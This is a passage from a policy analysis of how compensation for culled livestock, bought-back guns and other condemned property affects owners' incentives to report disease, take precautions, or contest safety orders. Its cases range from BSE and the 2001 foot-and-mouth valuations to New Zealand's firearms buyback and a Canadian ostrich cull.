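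Some people thought that later cuts made matters worse. The ministry lowered the maximum payment in April 1994, when it recalculated the figure to reflect the ages of the cattle that were falling ill. Kuchler and Hamm quote a 1998 Reuters report in which the scientist Richard Lacey said that farmers were under "enormous pressure" not to report BSE because of lower compensation. He may have been right, but he was giving an opinion about farmers' motives, and reports were already falling by then because the epidemic was past its peak.

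### When officials do the looking

A government can rely less on owners' reports if it tests the animals itself. In 1917, soon after scientists had found ways to detect tuberculosis in cattle early, the US Department of Agriculture began a campaign against the disease. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *An Impossible Undertaking*, agents inspected nearly every cattle farm in the country and condemned about 4 million animals that failed the test. Owners received less than full compensation. Olmstead and Rhode still judge the campaign a spectacular success, and credit incentives that drew in most farmers without creating too much moral hazard.

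Payment served a different purpose in this campaign, because the agents needed farmers to accept the test and its results but did not need them to notice and report sick cows. The campaign's history is consistent with the New Zealand model of Bicknell and colleagues, in which lower compensation reduced infection as long as testing was compulsory. The history is weak evidence about reporting, since partial payment might have failed badly if the department had waited for farmers to come forward.

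Before the federal campaign, by contrast, early private and state measures often strengthened the incentive to trade diseased cattle across state lines, Olmstead and Rhode (2004) found in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*. One unscrupulous dealer exposed thousands of dairy herds, and the families who kept them, to the disease. Owners probably had this incentive because they could still gain much by hiding a cow's infection and selling her where buyers and officials asked fewer questions. If one state pays partial compensation and its neighbour doesn't test, some owners will sell in the neighbouring state rather than take the payment.

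Some historians would tell the story less favourably. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call Olmstead and Rhode's book on American animal disease control, *Arresting Contagion*, "unabashedly upbeat" about regulation. Farmers also resisted the tuberculosis campaign, so the number of condemned cattle reflects both the government's power to enforce its tests and owners' willingness to cooperate.

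### What farmers say they would do

Most other evidence comes from asking farmers. *The effect of animal health compensation on 'positive' behaviours towards exotic disease* (Barnes, Moxey and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 107 papers in two months for Defra, the British government's farming department. It found very few that compared actual behaviour under different payments, and the main one on reporting was Kuchler and Hamm's.

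A Dutch scheme pays in full for healthy animals, half for sick ones and nothing for dead ones. If a herd of 100 pigs has two sick animals, the owner gets 99 per cent of its value. If he waits until 20 are sick and another 10 have died, he gets 80 per cent. Elbers and colleagues surveyed 76 pig farmers, and 56 per cent agreed that the difference between the rates for sick and dead animals was a good stimulus to report. On a separate question, 45 per cent, or about eight fewer farmers, agreed that the threat of a penalty for negligence was an important reason to report. With a sample of this size, the true share who considered the difference in rates a good stimulus could be anywhere from 45 to 67 per cent, even if the 76 were typical of Dutch pig farmers.

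In France, Lupo and colleagues interviewed 89 oyster farmers who had reported deaths among their stock and 27 who had not. Compensation for lost production was a clear incentive to report. However, some farmers were so used to the deaths that they no longer thought them worth reporting, and some did not know what the reports were for. Comparing the two groups is a strength of the study, but the interviews took place afterwards, when farmers could fit their reasons to what they had already done.

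Delgado and colleagues asked cattle producers in Texas to imagine foot-and-mouth disease on their farms, once with no outbreak under way and once during an epidemic. The producers mostly agreed that reporting a suspicious animal in normal times would have good economic and emotional consequences, but they were less likely to agree when the disease was already spreading. Hennessy's calculation with Bayes' rule, by contrast, indicates that a smaller payment would be enough during an epidemic. The Texan answers suggest that an epidemic may also make producers expect worse consequences from reporting, which would partly offset the reduction in the payment needed.

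The most recent survey, *Biosecurity indemnification and attitudes of United States swine producers* (Baye, Zia and colleagues, 2024), questioned pig farmers across the country between March and July 2022. Those who trusted government agencies, intended to call a vet or had a stronger sense of risk were more willing to report promptly. Farmers who had been in the industry longer seemed less likely to report, possibly because they had become complacent, like the French oyster farmers.

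Producers who earned more of their income from the farm were more willing to report. This is a little surprising, because in London in 1714 the cow keepers with the most milk trade to lose had the most reason to stay quiet. Pig farmers who depend on their herds may watch them more closely, or worry more about what an epidemic would do to their market. Or they may just have given the answer that sounds responsible. A survey about a hypothetical outbreak can't distinguish these explanations.

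Baye and colleagues also conclude that farmers would take more precautions if the government made compensation conditional on doing so. Their survey supports this less than they suggest, because it shows which farmers say they are more willing to invest and report, but not what the same farmers would do under different payment terms.

### Poultry in poorer countries

There is even less evidence on bird flu. Compensation is especially hard to make work for small poultry flocks. A household with 20 hens can eat or sell the sick ones the same afternoon, so a payment that arrives months later, or that the owner doubts will arrive, is a poor substitute.

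Barnes and colleagues cite two studies of farmers in poorer countries. Ifft and colleagues (2011) used household data from small poultry producers in Vietnam and found that decisions about managing disease could not be separated from other production decisions. A family that sees a higher risk of bird flu can spend more on precautions, buy fewer chicks or give up poultry. A change in reports after a new payment could therefore reflect a change in how many birds people keep. Oparinde and Birol (2012) used choice experiments to ask farmers in Nigeria which compensation arrangements they preferred. Farmers who prefer a scheme in such an experiment may still sell sick hens before an inspector comes.

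### Money, trust and shame

Economists and social researchers disagree about why farmers report, and their methods explain much of the difference. Economists generally model commercial farmers as maximising profit, sometimes allowing for a dislike of risk. In these models, higher payments make farmers more willing to report because the models include no other motive. Barnes and colleagues found that many of these models use little or no observed data, and that the published guidance on compensation mixes economic principles with rules of thumb and poorly described case studies.

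Social researchers tend to ask farmers about their reasons, and they hear about other things. Elbers and colleagues interviewed Dutch farmers and vets about swine fever and bird flu. People gave six main kinds of reason for not reporting:

- they did not know the early signs;
- they felt guilt or shame, or feared prejudice;
- they thought poorly of the control measures;
- they disliked what happened after a report;
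- they did not trust government bodies;
- they found the reporting procedure uncertain and opaque.

Money hardly features in this list, but it may still affect reporting. If all the farmers in a study are under the same compensation scheme, the payment cannot explain why one reports and another does not. Trust and shame vary from farmer to farmer, so their effects are easier to see. Barnes and colleagues found that behavioural studies rarely considered financial incentives, so there is little on which the two kinds of research could contradict each other.

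Shame and distrust both fit into Fraser's reporting condition. Shame raises the payment needed, as consequential loss does, while distrust reduces what a promised payment is worth to the farmer. Suppose a farmer in Fraser's example believes there is only a three-in-four chance that the government will pay. The lowest promise that gets him to report rises from 45.5 to 50 / (0.75 + 0.1), or about 59, and the highest promise at which he still takes precautions rises from 50 to about 67. A trusting neighbour would do both only for an offer between 45.5 and 50, so no single offer would work for both farmers. A government that built a reputation for paying promptly could get more reports without raising its rate.

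Barnes and colleagues recommend a mixture of regulation, money and persuasion, and the OECD's *Producer Incentives in Livestock Disease Management* also gives governments a large role in information and education. That advice is sensible, but there is little research on how much of each to use. For example, nobody has tested whether a higher payment can make up for distrust, or whether distrustful farmers ignore it. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the form of the incentive matters. In an experiment by Bocquého and colleagues, farmers in eastern France gave more weight to losses than to equal gains, so the threat of a lower payment might prompt more reports than a bonus of the same size. Barnes and colleagues note that no study has compared the two for livestock disease.

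### More reports, earlier reports or more disease

Reports can increase for several reasons, and the annual total alone doesn't show which. Suppose 100 herds become infected in a year and 40 owners report. The government raises the payment, and the next year 60 report. There may still be 100 infected herds, with a larger share of owners reporting. Or there may be 150 infected herds, with the same 40 per cent reporting. Or 20 owners who would have waited until the following year may have reported this year instead, in which case the next count will fall to 20 and the total over the two years will not have changed.

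Kuchler and Hamm propose a way to judge a scheme from its payments and reports alone. Cases become harder to find as a disease becomes rarer, so raising the payment should bring in fewer and fewer extra reports. If reports fall while the relative payment holds steady or rises, that is a sign of progress. If both fall, farmers may just have stopped looking, as they perhaps did with scrapie between 1962 and 1977. If reports keep rising along with the payment, the scheme probably won't eradicate the disease. The scrapie programme was failing by this test, because reports responded strongly to the payment throughout the programme's history. Kuchler and Hamm suggest that the payment was too low, or that sheep kept catching the disease from their surroundings, in which case no payment could have eradicated it.

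They also use a small model to show why finding more animals may do little good. Suppose that a share s of the breeding flock is susceptible to the disease, that this share grows at a rate g each year, and that farmers find and replace a fraction f of the susceptible animals. Some of the replacements will be susceptible too, so the next year's share is:

(1 + g − f)s + fs²

If there is no growth, only one animal in a hundred is susceptible and farmers find nine-tenths of those each year, the susceptible share falls to a hundredth of its original level in just over two years. If nine in ten are susceptible and farmers find only 1 per cent of those each year, it takes 21 years to reduce the share by 2 per cent, because most of the replacements are also susceptible. A higher payment raises the proportion of susceptible animals that farmers find. Whether that leads to less disease depends on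 how much of the flock is susceptible at the start and how quickly susceptibility spreads.

The BSE epidemic shows that Kuchler and Hamm's test, based on payments and reports, can mislead. The payment roughly doubled in February 1990 and reports rose until 1992, which would have looked like failure under the test. But cases then fell for years. The cows reported in 1990 had caught the disease long before, so the count reflected past infections and was a poor measure of whether new ones were under control. The test works best for diseases whose signs appear soon after infection, which is not true of BSE or scrapie.

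Testing animals that nobody has reported is a better check. Donnelly and colleagues used such tests to estimate how many infections the official count had missed. Regular tests before and after a change in the payment would show whether more owners were reporting or more animals were ill.

To tell whether owners are reporting sooner, researchers need to know how far the disease had progressed when each owner came forward. Officials commonly use the number of sick and dead animals on the farm as a rough guide, though a fast-moving disease can kill many animals before even a prompt owner calls the vet. Under a scheme like the Dutch one, officials have to count the healthy, sick and dead animals in each reported herd to calculate the payment. Researchers could use those records to check whether farmers report earlier when the rates change, provided they compare outbreaks of the same disease.

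## How should the rate be set?

The Dutch count of healthy, sick and dead pigs determines what share of the herd's value an owner receives, but someone must still decide what a healthy pig is worth. An authority can send a valuer to look at each animal, or it can publish a flat rate, a payment fixed in advance for a whole class of product. A flat rate saves time and gives the owner no valuer to pressure, but it ignores differences between pigs.

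Suppose that compensation is a flat 60, and that an owner could sell a failed item for 60 per cent of its value by not reporting the failure. An owner whose item is worth 40 will gladly report a failure, because he receives 20 more than the item was worth, but this also gives him no reason to prevent one. Even a free precaution that cut the chance of failure by 20 percentage points would leave him 4 worse off on average. The same precaution would save the owner of an item worth 120 an average of 12. If his item fails anyway, he can sell it quietly for 72, so he will hide the failure unless the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than 12. He might instead go to court. With a one-in-three chance of winning the full 120 instead of 60, it would be worth spending up to 20 on lawyers.

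Paying a fixed percentage of each item's true value would avoid both problems. At 70 per cent, the owners would receive 28, 42 and 84, more than they would get from a quiet sale and less than a sound item is worth. But the true value is hard to establish quickly when the item has already failed and the owner, and sometimes the valuer, gains from a high figure.

Publishing a flat rate and letting anyone who dislikes it ask for a valuation costs more than using either method alone, even if every valuation is accurate.

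| Value of the item | Flat rate only | Valuation only | Owner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 240 |

If owners can choose between a flat rate and a valuation, those with poor items take the flat rate and those with good items take the valuation. The authority therefore still overpays for the poor items and no longer saves money on the good ones.

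### The British tariff of 2001

British ministers offered farmers this choice during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Compensation came to about £1,158 million for 4.2 million animals, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002).

At first, professional valuers priced every herd. The agriculture department hired them but let each farmer pick one from a local list, to encourage cooperation and avoid disputes. A valuer earned 1 per cent of the value he set, with a minimum of £500 a day and a maximum of £1,500. When his valuations for the day totalled between £50,000 and £150,000, each extra £1,000 therefore earned him £10 and the farmer £1,000. Some farmers may have shopped around for a generous valuer, which the valuers' professional body called a "corrosive practice". The department thought that the daily cap limited the temptation to overvalue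 and that there was no widespread abuse. The fees came to about £10 million, less than 1 per cent of the compensation.

Ministers worried more about speed, because they thought valuations were holding up slaughter on infected farms. On 22 March they introduced a card of standard rates, running from £150 to £1,100 for cattle, £32 to £150 for sheep and £18 to £520 for pigs. The department set the rates within the top quarter of market prices before the outbreak to make the card attractive. Any farmer could refuse the rates and call a valuer. Officials expected at least 70 per cent to accept, but only 4 per cent did.

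The National Audit Office concluded that the card had acted as a floor under valuations. A farmer could take the standard rate for his poor and average animals and have the better ones valued separately. Valuers had no open market to guide them and could hardly value a client's cows below the rate the government was offering everyone. The average valuation of cattle rose from £905 when the card came in to £1,300 in July, and that of sheep from £100 to £210. The department abolished the card on 30 July.

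The card was probably only one cause of the rise. The National Audit Office says that it "contributed", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The office's weekly averages put cattle at about £500 in the first four weeks of the epidemic, £1,500 at the peak in May and £1,200 in September. These averages don't fully agree with the other figures, but if the two sets are roughly comparable, cattle valuations had already risen by four-fifths when the card appeared. Valuers were allowing for the shortage they expected once markets reopened, as they had in the epidemic of 1967–68. The minister Elliot Morley later told the Commons that such reasoning rested on assumption and was "clearly unsatisfactory" (Hansard, 2003).

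Rising valuations also meant that the first farmers to lose their herds got the least for them. By April 2002, the department had received 1,430 complaints and disputes, many of them from farmers who had compared valuations with their neighbours or wanted the card backdated to the start of the outbreak. Symptoms of foot-and-mouth appear too quickly for an owner to delay reporting a case for two months until the price improves, but an owner could do so with a slower disease or a faulty product that still works most of the time.

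On the day the card came in, the department also opened a voluntary scheme for healthy animals that farmers couldn't move or sell because of the movement bans. It paid flat rates of up to 90 per cent of those on the card, including £900 for a breeding cow. These rates were generally thought to be higher than an open market would have paid. Farmers registered over a million animals in the first fortnight, though many of the early applications were duplicates. By early April, officials were noting that the payments gave farmers an incentive to let their livestock become welfare problems. Animals that really were suffering waited up to six weeks for collection, and some died first. Demand fell after the department cut the rates, but it was easing the movement bans in the same months, so the fall can't be put down to the cuts alone. Even with flat rates, the scheme cost £164 million in slaughter,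 disposal and administration, on top of the £205 million it paid farmers.

### A table of averages for tuberculous cattle

Valuers chosen by farmers had also pushed up payments for bovine tuberculosis. The Auditor General for Wales estimated that payments in 2002 were at least 50 per cent above market prices. In 2006, England replaced most individual valuations with a table, and this time owners could not opt out. The table had 47 categories, based on the animal's age, sex, type (beef or dairy) and pedigree status. Owners received the category's average sale price over the previous month for ordinary cattle and the previous six months for pedigree cattle. The government kept individual valuation for categories with too few sales to calculate an average.

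David Partridge's company had about 900 cattle in Devon, including a herd of unusually productive Holsteins. In February 2006, eight of the cows failed a tuberculosis test. One valuer estimated that they would have been worth an average of £3,156 each if healthy, and another estimated £2,900, but the compensation table set the payment at just over £1,000 each. The company argued that the table broke the principle of equality in European law by treating very different animals alike. Its experts examined sales of pedigree dairy cows in spring 2005, when the average price was about £1,000, and found that 6 per cent had sold for more than double that. The most expensive cow sold for £17,000 and the cheapest for £210, so a payment based on the average would have been a seventeenth of the first cow's value and almost five times the second's.

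The company won in the High Court and lost on appeal. In the Court of Appeal's *Partridge Farms Ltd, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2009), Lord Justice Lawrence Collins reasoned that a cow that has tested positive is worth only the salvage value of her carcass, about £235 on average, whatever she would have sold for before the test. Every owner of pedigree cattle got more than that, so he concluded that the government had not discriminated against anyone. He held that a general rule may hurt some people more than others if it rests on objective criteria and addresses a problem of public importance. He added that any line between ordinary and "high value" cattle would create new grievances among owners whose cattle fell just below it. He would have found any discrimination justified, since officials expected the table to save about £9 million a year in excessive payments.

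This answers the legal question, but £235 is the wrong figure for predicting what owners will do, because a buyer who doesn't know that a cow is sick would pay far more. The table probably did little harm to reporting here, because officials were testing for the disease themselves. If the same table were used for a disease that only the owner can see, it would give owners of the best herds the strongest reason not to report it.

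The effect on prevention is harder to judge. A loss of £2,000 a cow should make an owner very careful, but only if precautions work. The High Court judge was not satisfied that farmers had effective and practicable ways to keep tuberculosis out, and he doubted that they could generally buy insurance in the worst-affected areas. The Court of Appeal accepted that whether farmers could get insurance was debatable and left such judgements to ministers.

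The salvage argument would not work for a product that is still valuable when the government takes it away. In *Regina (Kelsall and Others) v Secretary of State for Environment*, mink farmers challenged the compensation they received when fur farming became illegal. In 2003, the judge who later sided with Partridge Farms quashed the compensation scheme as arbitrary and unfair, partly because it ignored the higher value of premium brands.

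### New Zealand's price list for guns

After attacks on two Christchurch mosques killed 51 people in March 2019, New Zealand's parliament banned many semi-automatic firearms. Licensed owners had from 20 June to 20 December to hand them in for payment. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) describes how police set the rates. The accounting firm KPMG worked out a base price for each make and model from its market value just before the attacks. Owners received 95 per cent of that price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70 per cent for a used one in good order and 25 per cent for one in poor condition.

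New Zealand's gun buyback combined a flat rate with some valuation. Assessors only had to choose between three grades, so the payment for a rifle with a base price of NZ$2,000 would be $1,900, $1,400 or $500. The choice between "used" and "poor" still changed the payment by $900. Assessors put 58 per cent of the guns handed in into the top grade and only 2 per cent into the bottom one. Owners may have looked after their guns well, or assessors may have graded generously. People with worn-out guns may also have thought a quarter of the base price was not worth the trip.

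An owner who thought the list undervalued his gun could ask a panel to value it, as British farmers could call a valuer in 2001. He did not choose the panel, and he had to pay a non-refundable fee of $138. Such a fee discourages owners from asking for a valuation just in case it comes out higher. A modified gun qualified for a valuation only if the owner had reasonable grounds to think it worth at least 30 per cent more than the listed price.

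People could still gain by moving an item from one class to another. When KPMG set the prices of parts, it had to consider that owners might dismantle a gun and claim more for the pieces than for the whole. Dealers received only what their stock had cost them, while private owners received closer to the retail price, so a dealer could profit by presenting stock as his own collection. Police meant to keep dealers away from the public collection events, but the block did not work at first, and about a fifth of dealers handed in personal items there.

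The police also raised 273 payments after the owners had handed in their guns, including 42 where better information had increased the listed price. Someone who handed in a gun in July therefore did not lose money if its listed price rose in October. British farmers who asked for the same treatment in 2001 were still in dispute a year later.

The Auditor-General judged that the police had managed the scheme well, though administration would cost up to $35 million instead of the planned $18 million, on top of about $120 million in compensation. In a survey of 438 people at collection events, 78 per cent called their payment fair, but the survey did not include owners who kept their guns and stayed away.

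Nobody knows what share of the banned guns the scheme reached. By February 2020, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns. Police estimates of the number in the country before the ban ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the scheme may have reached nearly all of them or only about a quarter. The Auditor-General could not say whether it had been value for money. The police had better records of military-style semi-automatics, which already required a special endorsement on the owner's licence. They had about 15,000 of these on record, and by February they had collected or otherwise accounted for 95 per cent. The price list covered both recorded and unrecorded guns, so the high figure may be due more to the records than to the rates, because an owner has little chance of hiding a gun that is on a police list.

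### Rewarding speed and care

A rate can also depend on what the owner did. The simplest way to reward an early report is to pay less for animals that are already sick or dead, because officials can count them without proving when the farmer first noticed a problem. The exact rates matter, though. The Dutch scale pays the full price for each healthy pig and half for each sick one. If an owner could quietly sell any pig that can still stand for half price, he would never do better by selling than by reporting.

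The British rule for poultry rewards fast reporting more strongly, since it pays nothing for diseased birds. But once more than half of a flock is sick, an owner who could sell the flock at half price would make more by selling than by reporting. The rule therefore leads attentive owners to report sooner, but gives those who miss the first few days a reason never to report. In practice, obviously sick birds are hard to sell, which limits this problem.

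Such a rule also makes the payment depend on how fast officials work. Brick Court Chambers' *High Court finds DEFRA unlawfully failing to compensate farmers for preventive culls* (2024) explains that during recent bird flu outbreaks the government's veterinary agency often condemned a flock and then took some time to kill it. Healthy birds caught the disease in the meantime, and their owners got nothing for them. If 300 birds in a flock of 10,000 are sick when the farmer reports, he might expect payment for 9,700, but he would be paid for only 5,000 if half the flock fell ill before the cull. In October 2022, the government announced that it would settle compensation at the outset of a planned cull instead of at the end. Poultry businesses that sued over the 2021–22 outbreak won in the High Court but lost on appeal, according to FTB Chambers' *Court of Appeal Upholds Government's Interpretation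 of Poultry Culling Compensation Legislation* (2024). Whatever the statute required, the earlier date encourages reporting more, because a farmer controls when he reports but not when the cull team arrives.

Australian governments, by contrast, pay market value for animals that die of the disease as well as for those they order destroyed. Under the rules in Animal Health Australia's *Cost Shared Compensation under the Emergency Animal Disease Response Agreement (EADRA)* (2023), a state may withhold compensation from an owner who helped the disease to spread, for example by failing to report promptly or by breaking movement controls. A farmer whose animals die overnight, before he can report the disease, can therefore still be compensated. But to penalise late reporting, officials must show that the farmer knew, or should have known, about the disease, and must be willing to ruin him financially.

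English magistrates in the 1740s were unwilling to be strict about dates and let false ones pass, but the Australian agreement gives officials a reason to be stricter. Governments and livestock industries normally share the cost of an approved response, but the agreement excludes payments to owners who reported late, so a state that compensated such an owner out of sympathy would usually have to pay the whole sum itself.

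Australia's scheme also addresses the British problem of rising valuations. Owners first receive the market value their animals had when the outbreak began. Standard values agreed in advance apply to most commercial stock, while licensed valuers assess breeding and other high-value animals. If prices then rise, owners receive a top-up only when they restock, and only with prior approval. Valuers therefore do not need to guess how a shortage will affect prices.

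### Requiring precautions

US poultry rules make compensation depend on the precautions a farm took before an outbreak. After the bird flu outbreak that began in 2014, the federal animal health agency, APHIS, started requiring audits of larger producers' biosecurity plans at least every two years (Mondaq, *New Conditions for Indemnification When Poultry Flocks Are Infected by HPAI*). On 31 December 2024, APHIS (2024) tightened the conditions with an interim rule that took effect immediately. To be eligible for future compensation, a commercial farm that has had bird flu must now pass a biosecurity audit before it restocks, and farms in the buffer zone around an outbreak must pass one before they bring in new birds.

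APHIS also does not pay for a flock that an owner moves into an active infected zone if the birds catch the disease before the restrictions end or within 14 days afterwards. A producer who does not make the corrections an audit recommends receives no compensation for later infections in the same outbreak. The agency invited comments on the rule until March 2025 and later reopened the comment period.

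In theory, a condition of this kind is powerful, because it removes most of the conflict between reporting and prevention. Take Fraser's farm again, with its healthy herd worth 100, and suppose that the government pays 90 for a reported outbreak. If it pays everyone, a farmer who takes precautions averages 87.5 and one who doesn't averages 95.5, so he will skip them. If it pays only careful farmers, the careless one has to fall back on a quick sale at 50, and his average drops to 77.5 even if he never pays a fine. The careful farmer now comes out well ahead, at a rate far above the old ceiling of 50. (These figures are calculated from Fraser's model.)

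The drawback is that the careless farmer no longer has any reason to report, since he would get nothing for reporting and 50 for selling up. An audit before restocking helps, because the agency learns which farms have failed and can watch them more closely. If officials checked precautions only after an outbreak, an owner who doubted he would pass would do better not to report it.

Few studies have measured how conditions on compensation work, and they mostly record what farmers say. Tonsor's *Impact of Indemnity Expectations on Producer Biosecurity Effort* used a 2017 survey of 138 American pig producers, who chose between hypothetical biosecurity packages with different costs and benefits. About a third expected the government to compensate only farmers who could document their precautions, 38 per cent expected it to compensate everyone, and the rest expected no compensation. Among those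 who expected conditions, paying producers $1 more per pig to invest, combined with a one-point improvement in outbreak risk, raised the projected share who would invest by 10.9 percentage points. The increase was 7.4 points among those who expected everyone to be compensated and 6.6 points among those who expected no compensation.

Tonsor concludes that clear conditions on compensation have social value. That may well be true, but these producers formed their own expectations, and a farmer who already keeps good records may be more inclined to think that the government will ask for them. The producers who expected no compensation responded least, even though an outbreak would cost them the most, which suggests that the groups differed in other ways too.

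### Paying promptly

Prompt payment is the least contentious measure. If a farmer has to borrow at 2 per cent a month until the money comes, a payment of 46 that takes six months is worth about 41 to him on the day he reports, which is less than the 45.5 he needs in Fraser's example. The government could close the gap by promising 51 or by paying the 46 on time.

New Zealand's Auditor-General found that gun owners received their money in a timely manner, but there was no slower scheme to compare it with.

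### Who provides the money

The source of the money affects how carefully people watch the rate. British taxpayers funded most of the foot-and-mouth compensation in 2001, and the European Commission had advanced £217 million towards it by February 2002, according to Hansard's *Foot and Mouth* (2002). An outside funder can help restrain generous valuers. After an outbreak of swine fever, the Commission cut a Dutch claim because it thought the pigs had been valued too highly.

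New Zealand's public accident insurer, which pays for gunshot injuries, agreed to contribute up to $40 million to the gun buy-back. It calculated that each dollar would save $1.76 in claims over 20 years. The auditors called the assumptions reasonable but noted that they involved a lot of judgement.

For livestock, the main alternative to taxpayer funding is an industry levy. OECD's *Livestock Diseases* compares five countries. The Canadian federal government pays for everything, and in Vietnam central and provincial funds share the cost. The Australian and German governments always pay part. In the Netherlands, the livestock industry covers the whole cost of an outbreak up to a negotiated ceiling. For foot-and-mouth in Australia, governments pay 80 per cent and the affected industries 20 per cent, according to Animal Health Australia. The federal government initially lends the industries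 their share and recovers it through levies on producers.

A levy gives an individual farmer very little extra reason to be careful. Suppose an industry has 1,000 equal farms, each with a herd worth 100, and funds all the compensation through a levy. A farmer who loses his herd receives 100 and pays back 0.1 through the levy, so the moral hazard is almost unchanged.

It does change his interest in other people's farms. He may suspect a neighbour of hiding a case. If officials hear of it now, they will cull one herd and he will pay 0.1. If they don't and the disease spreads to 200 farms, his share will be 20. He therefore has nearly 20 at stake in getting the case reported, besides the risk to his own animals. Where the industry pays only a fifth of the cost, as with foot-and-mouth in Australia, he has about 4 at stake. He also has a reason to want strict conditions on payment, since some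 of his money goes to careless farmers.

Farmers may not act on this interest, however. Each of the 999 others would rather someone else reported the neighbour, particularly if the neighbour is a friend. A small industry has an advantage here, because each farm pays a larger share and farmers know more about one another's business. But if a report would close the export market to all of them, close neighbours may instead help to keep the disease secret and press the owner to wait in the hope that it dies out, and a levy gives them another reason to do so.

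A ceiling on the industry's contribution weakens the incentive to watch just when an outbreak becomes serious. If the Dutch arrangement applied to these 1,000 farms with a ceiling of 5,000, no farmer would pay more than 5, whether the disease reached 50 farms or 500. Without a ceiling, though, one bad epidemic could bankrupt the farms that had escaped infection. A farmer's levy could instead depend on his own precautions, with a discount for passing an audit. That would give him a reason to be careful even in years without disease.

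## When do owners fight a safety order instead of taking the payment?

Some owners will go to court whoever provides the money. They may dispute the amount, as Partridge Farms did when it objected to a table of average cattle prices, or they may argue that the product was not dangerous or that the order did not cover it. An owner who only wants more money can hand over the product now and argue later, but one who disputes the order itself has to keep the product until the case is over, because otherwise it will be destroyed before the court rules.

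### When a contest pays

Suppose that an owner who contests an order and loses still gets the payment, D. Let V be the private value of keeping the product, π the chance of winning and c the legal cost. Contesting brings πV + (1 − π)D − c on average, and obeying brings D. A contest therefore pays if:

π(V − D) > c

Suppose a product is worth 100 to its owner, a lawsuit costs 3 and has a 10% chance of overturning the safety order, and an owner who loses still receives the payment. Suing is then worthwhile on average only if the payment is below 70. An owner offered 60 has a 10% chance of gaining another 40, which is worth 4 on average, or 1 after the cost of the lawsuit. An owner offered 80 would lose 1 on average by suing.

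Courts often suspend an order while they hear the case, so the owner can go on using the product. If g is the gain from that delay, the owner sues when π(V − D) + g > c. A product that earns 1 a month brings in 9 during a nine-month case. If the case costs less than that, the owner would sue even if he were certain to lose and the government had offered him the product's full value.

V is the product's value to its owner, so one can make the rule fit any lawsuit afterwards by assuming that the owner valued the product highly enough to sue. A real test needs an independent measure of V, such as a market price, or evidence that better offers lead to fewer lawsuits.

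### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What officials have to show | What owners tend to dispute | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | This item failed a test | The test | Geronimo the alpaca |
| Exposure | It was close to an item that failed | Whether it is infected | Canadian ostriches |
| Distance | It stands within a fixed radius | The radius | Florida citrus trees |
| Precaution | It belongs to a class that may become dangerous | The need for the order, or the power to make it | Danish mink |

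For triggers further down the table, officials have less evidence against each item, so more of the condemned items are sound. As an invented example, suppose that a sound item is worth 100 and a dangerous one nothing, and that 90, 50, 10 and 1 per cent of the items condemned under the four triggers are dangerous. Keeping an item is then worth 10, 50, 90 or 99 on average. With the same legal cost and chance of winning as before, the payment needed to prevent a lawsuit is zero for a confirmed failure, 20 for exposure, 60 for distance and 69 for precaution. The wider triggers also cover more owners, who can share a lawyer.

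Owners have less room to dispute whether a tree stands within the set distance, which can be measured, than whether a cow was "exposed". A distance rule should therefore cause fewer disputes about individual items and more about the rule itself.

### The ostriches at Edgewood

Universal Ostrich Farms, a family business in British Columbia, kept about 450 ostriches in outdoor pens around a pond that attracted wild ducks. In December 2024, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (2025), many of the birds developed flu-like symptoms and 25 to 30 died over three weeks. Owners must notify an inspector if they suspect avian flu, but the farm did not report the deaths. An anonymous caller told the agency about them on 28 December. Two carcasses tested positive on 31 December, and 41 minutes later an inspector ordered the farm to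 dispose of every ostrich by 1 February 2025.

Two dead birds tested positive, and the agency condemned the rest because of exposure. Under its policy, the agency condemns every susceptible bird that was equally likely to have been exposed after a single positive laboratory result. A committee can exempt a separate group, but it refused the farm's request on 10 January. The last of 69 deaths came five days later. The farm then asked for more tests, and the agency refused those too.

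The farm could receive up to C$3,000 a bird, or roughly C$1.2 million, Global News reported. It went to court instead.

| Court | Suspension of the order | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court | Until it ruled | The order and the refusal of an exemption were reasonable |
| Federal Court of Appeal | Until it ruled | Appeal dismissed, 21 August 2025 |
| Supreme Court of Canada | From 24 September | Refused to hear an appeal, 6 November 2025 |

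After its ruling, the appeal court accepted that a cull would do the farm irreparable harm but let it go ahead in the public interest, according to Canadian Lawyer. The Supreme Court then temporarily suspended the cull, and during the suspension the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2025) took custody of the flock and counted 300 to 330 birds. The docket of the Supreme Court of Canada (2025) records the court's final refusal, a little over nine months after the original deadline. The agency carried out the cull that month.

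Under the contest rule, money alone does not easily explain this case. If the farm had a one-in-twenty chance of winning and faced legal costs of C$100,000 (both figures are illustrative), the flock would have to be worth C$2 million more to it than the payment for a challenge to make financial sense. That is about C$8,000 a bird, well over twice the cap. The chance of winning was probably low from the start, because the courts asked only whether the agency had acted reasonably and would not reweigh the science. Blake (2025), in *The legal inevitability of the ostrich cull*, argues that the farm was bound to lose because judicial review does not allow a challenge to the wisdom of a policy.

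The delay can't have earned the farm much either, as the birds were in quarantine. But it kept them alive, and the farm tried to use their apparent recovery as new evidence. The appeal court refused to admit it because the judges were reviewing the decision on the facts the agency had at the time. They suggested that the farm take any new evidence to the agency or the minister. There was also some hope of a political reprieve, as CKOM quotes a member of the provincial legislature who wanted the federal government to find a "way out". So the farm may have had a better chance of saving the flock than of winning in court.

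Even so, Pasitney, the farm's spokesperson, told Global News that no amount of money would be enough. She described the flock as recovered and resilient, and called the policy of killing whole flocks dangerous. An owner who believes that her birds became more valuable by surviving will consider a compensation cap based on ordinary ostriches too low.

The payment may even have helped fund the case. The farm's first lawyer secured unpaid fees against the farm's property, including the compensation it would receive if the flock were destroyed. The farm later claimed that this gave the lawyer a conflict of interest, but the appeal court did not accept the claim. A higher payment reduces what an owner gains by winning, but it also gives an owner short of cash more to borrow against.

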